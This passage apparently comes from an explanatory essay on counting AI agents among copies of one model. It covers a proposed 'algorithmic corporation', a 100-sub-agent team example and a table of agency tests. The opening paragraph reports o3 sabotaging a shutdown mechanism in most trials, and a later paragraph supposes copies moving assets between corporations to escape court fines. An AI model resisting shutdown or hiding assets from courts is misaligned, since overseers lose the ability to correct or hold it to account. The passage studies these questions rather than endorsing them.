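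A 2025 experiment cited by Arbel and colleagues provides a little evidence about how AI systems respond to the existence of copies. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Some prompts warned that the computer held the model's only copy and that the model would never run again. With this warning, models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the words "never run again" might have had the same effect without any mention of copies.

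As a solution, Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts and face lawsuits, and its actions would have legal effect only if they carried its digital certificate. The AI managers would have a reason to give full access only to systems that shared their goals, because others might spend the A-corp's assets on something else. A-corps that chose badly would tend to run out of resources. Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corps that survive to behave as agents with coherent goals, however many copies each contains.

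The law would then count A-corps instead of copies, but that count could still be too high. Suppose copies of one program manage two A-corps and care only about their combined success. One A-corp could give its assets to the other before a court imposed a fine, just as Anna could give hers to Betty. Arbel and colleagues say their proposal works whether or not copies care about one another, provided the copies belong to the same A-corp, but the proposal doesn't ensure that they will.

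### A team of a hundred

The story of seventeen copies in *How to Count AIs* is set in 2030, but developers already offer larger teams. The article quotes the makers of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, as saying that it can direct up to 100 sub-agents. Suppose one coordinator and 100 sub-agents all run the same model and must search 100 files for errors.

If all 100 sub-agents had identical instructions and used no randomness, they would all search the same file. If each picked one of the 100 files at random, they would cover about 63 on average. If a coordinator assigned each a different file, they would cover all 100. A model that treats the team as one agent therefore predicts the coordinated team well and the other two badly, though all three consist of the same copies.

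If the coordinator and the sub-agents all pursue the total number of errors found, the colouring rule counts the team as one agent. The sub-agents could still be separate individuals by Doubrovinski's conditions, in which case the team would be 101 individuals and one agent. For example, each sub-agent might write pages of notes but send the coordinator only "no errors found", so a change to the notes would barely affect anything outside that sub-agent.

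It is largely an open question whether real teams of language models behave like this. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss how their framework could apply to such teams but demonstrate it on other systems. They also cite work suggesting that competitive pressure may lead individually rational AI agents to use up a shared resource quickly, which a single agent with a stake in the total would try to avoid. Researchers could test a team by changing its goal in the coordinator's instructions and checking whether the sub-agents' combined work changes as a single decision-maker's would. Repeating the test without the coordinator would show whether the copies can act as a single agent on their own.

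### The other tests

Integrated information theory identifies entities by the physical hardware, whatever program it runs. If two machines exchange no signals, separating them loses no integrated information, so no entity can include parts of both, even if their programs are identical. Within each machine, the number of entities depends on its circuits, not on how many copies of the program it runs.

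Each copy passes the coherence test if its own choices are consistent, and the group may pass too. The information test and Markov blankets again give no definite count.

| Test | Where the agent ends | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Doubrovinski's conditions, parity rule | Around each of the four moving squares | Four individuals from time q |
| Doubrovinski's conditions, programs | Around each copy, if disturbances do not pass between them | N individuals |
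| Prediction test | Around each copy if they get in each other's way, around all of them if they make sacrifices for a common goal | N or one, with one policy in either case |
| Causal adaptation test | Around each copy if each has its own score, around all of them if they share one | N or one |
| Causal adaptation test, weights as the only decision | Around the copies and their training process | One |
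| Causal abstraction test | Around all the copies, if a single decision-maker would act as they do | One, if the group passes |
| Coherence test | Around one copy or a group | No definite number |
| Exclusion rule | Within each machine, if the machines exchange no signals | Depends on the hardware |
| Information test | Around any copy or group whose past predicts its future | No definite number |
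| Markov blanket | Around one copy or all of them | No number |
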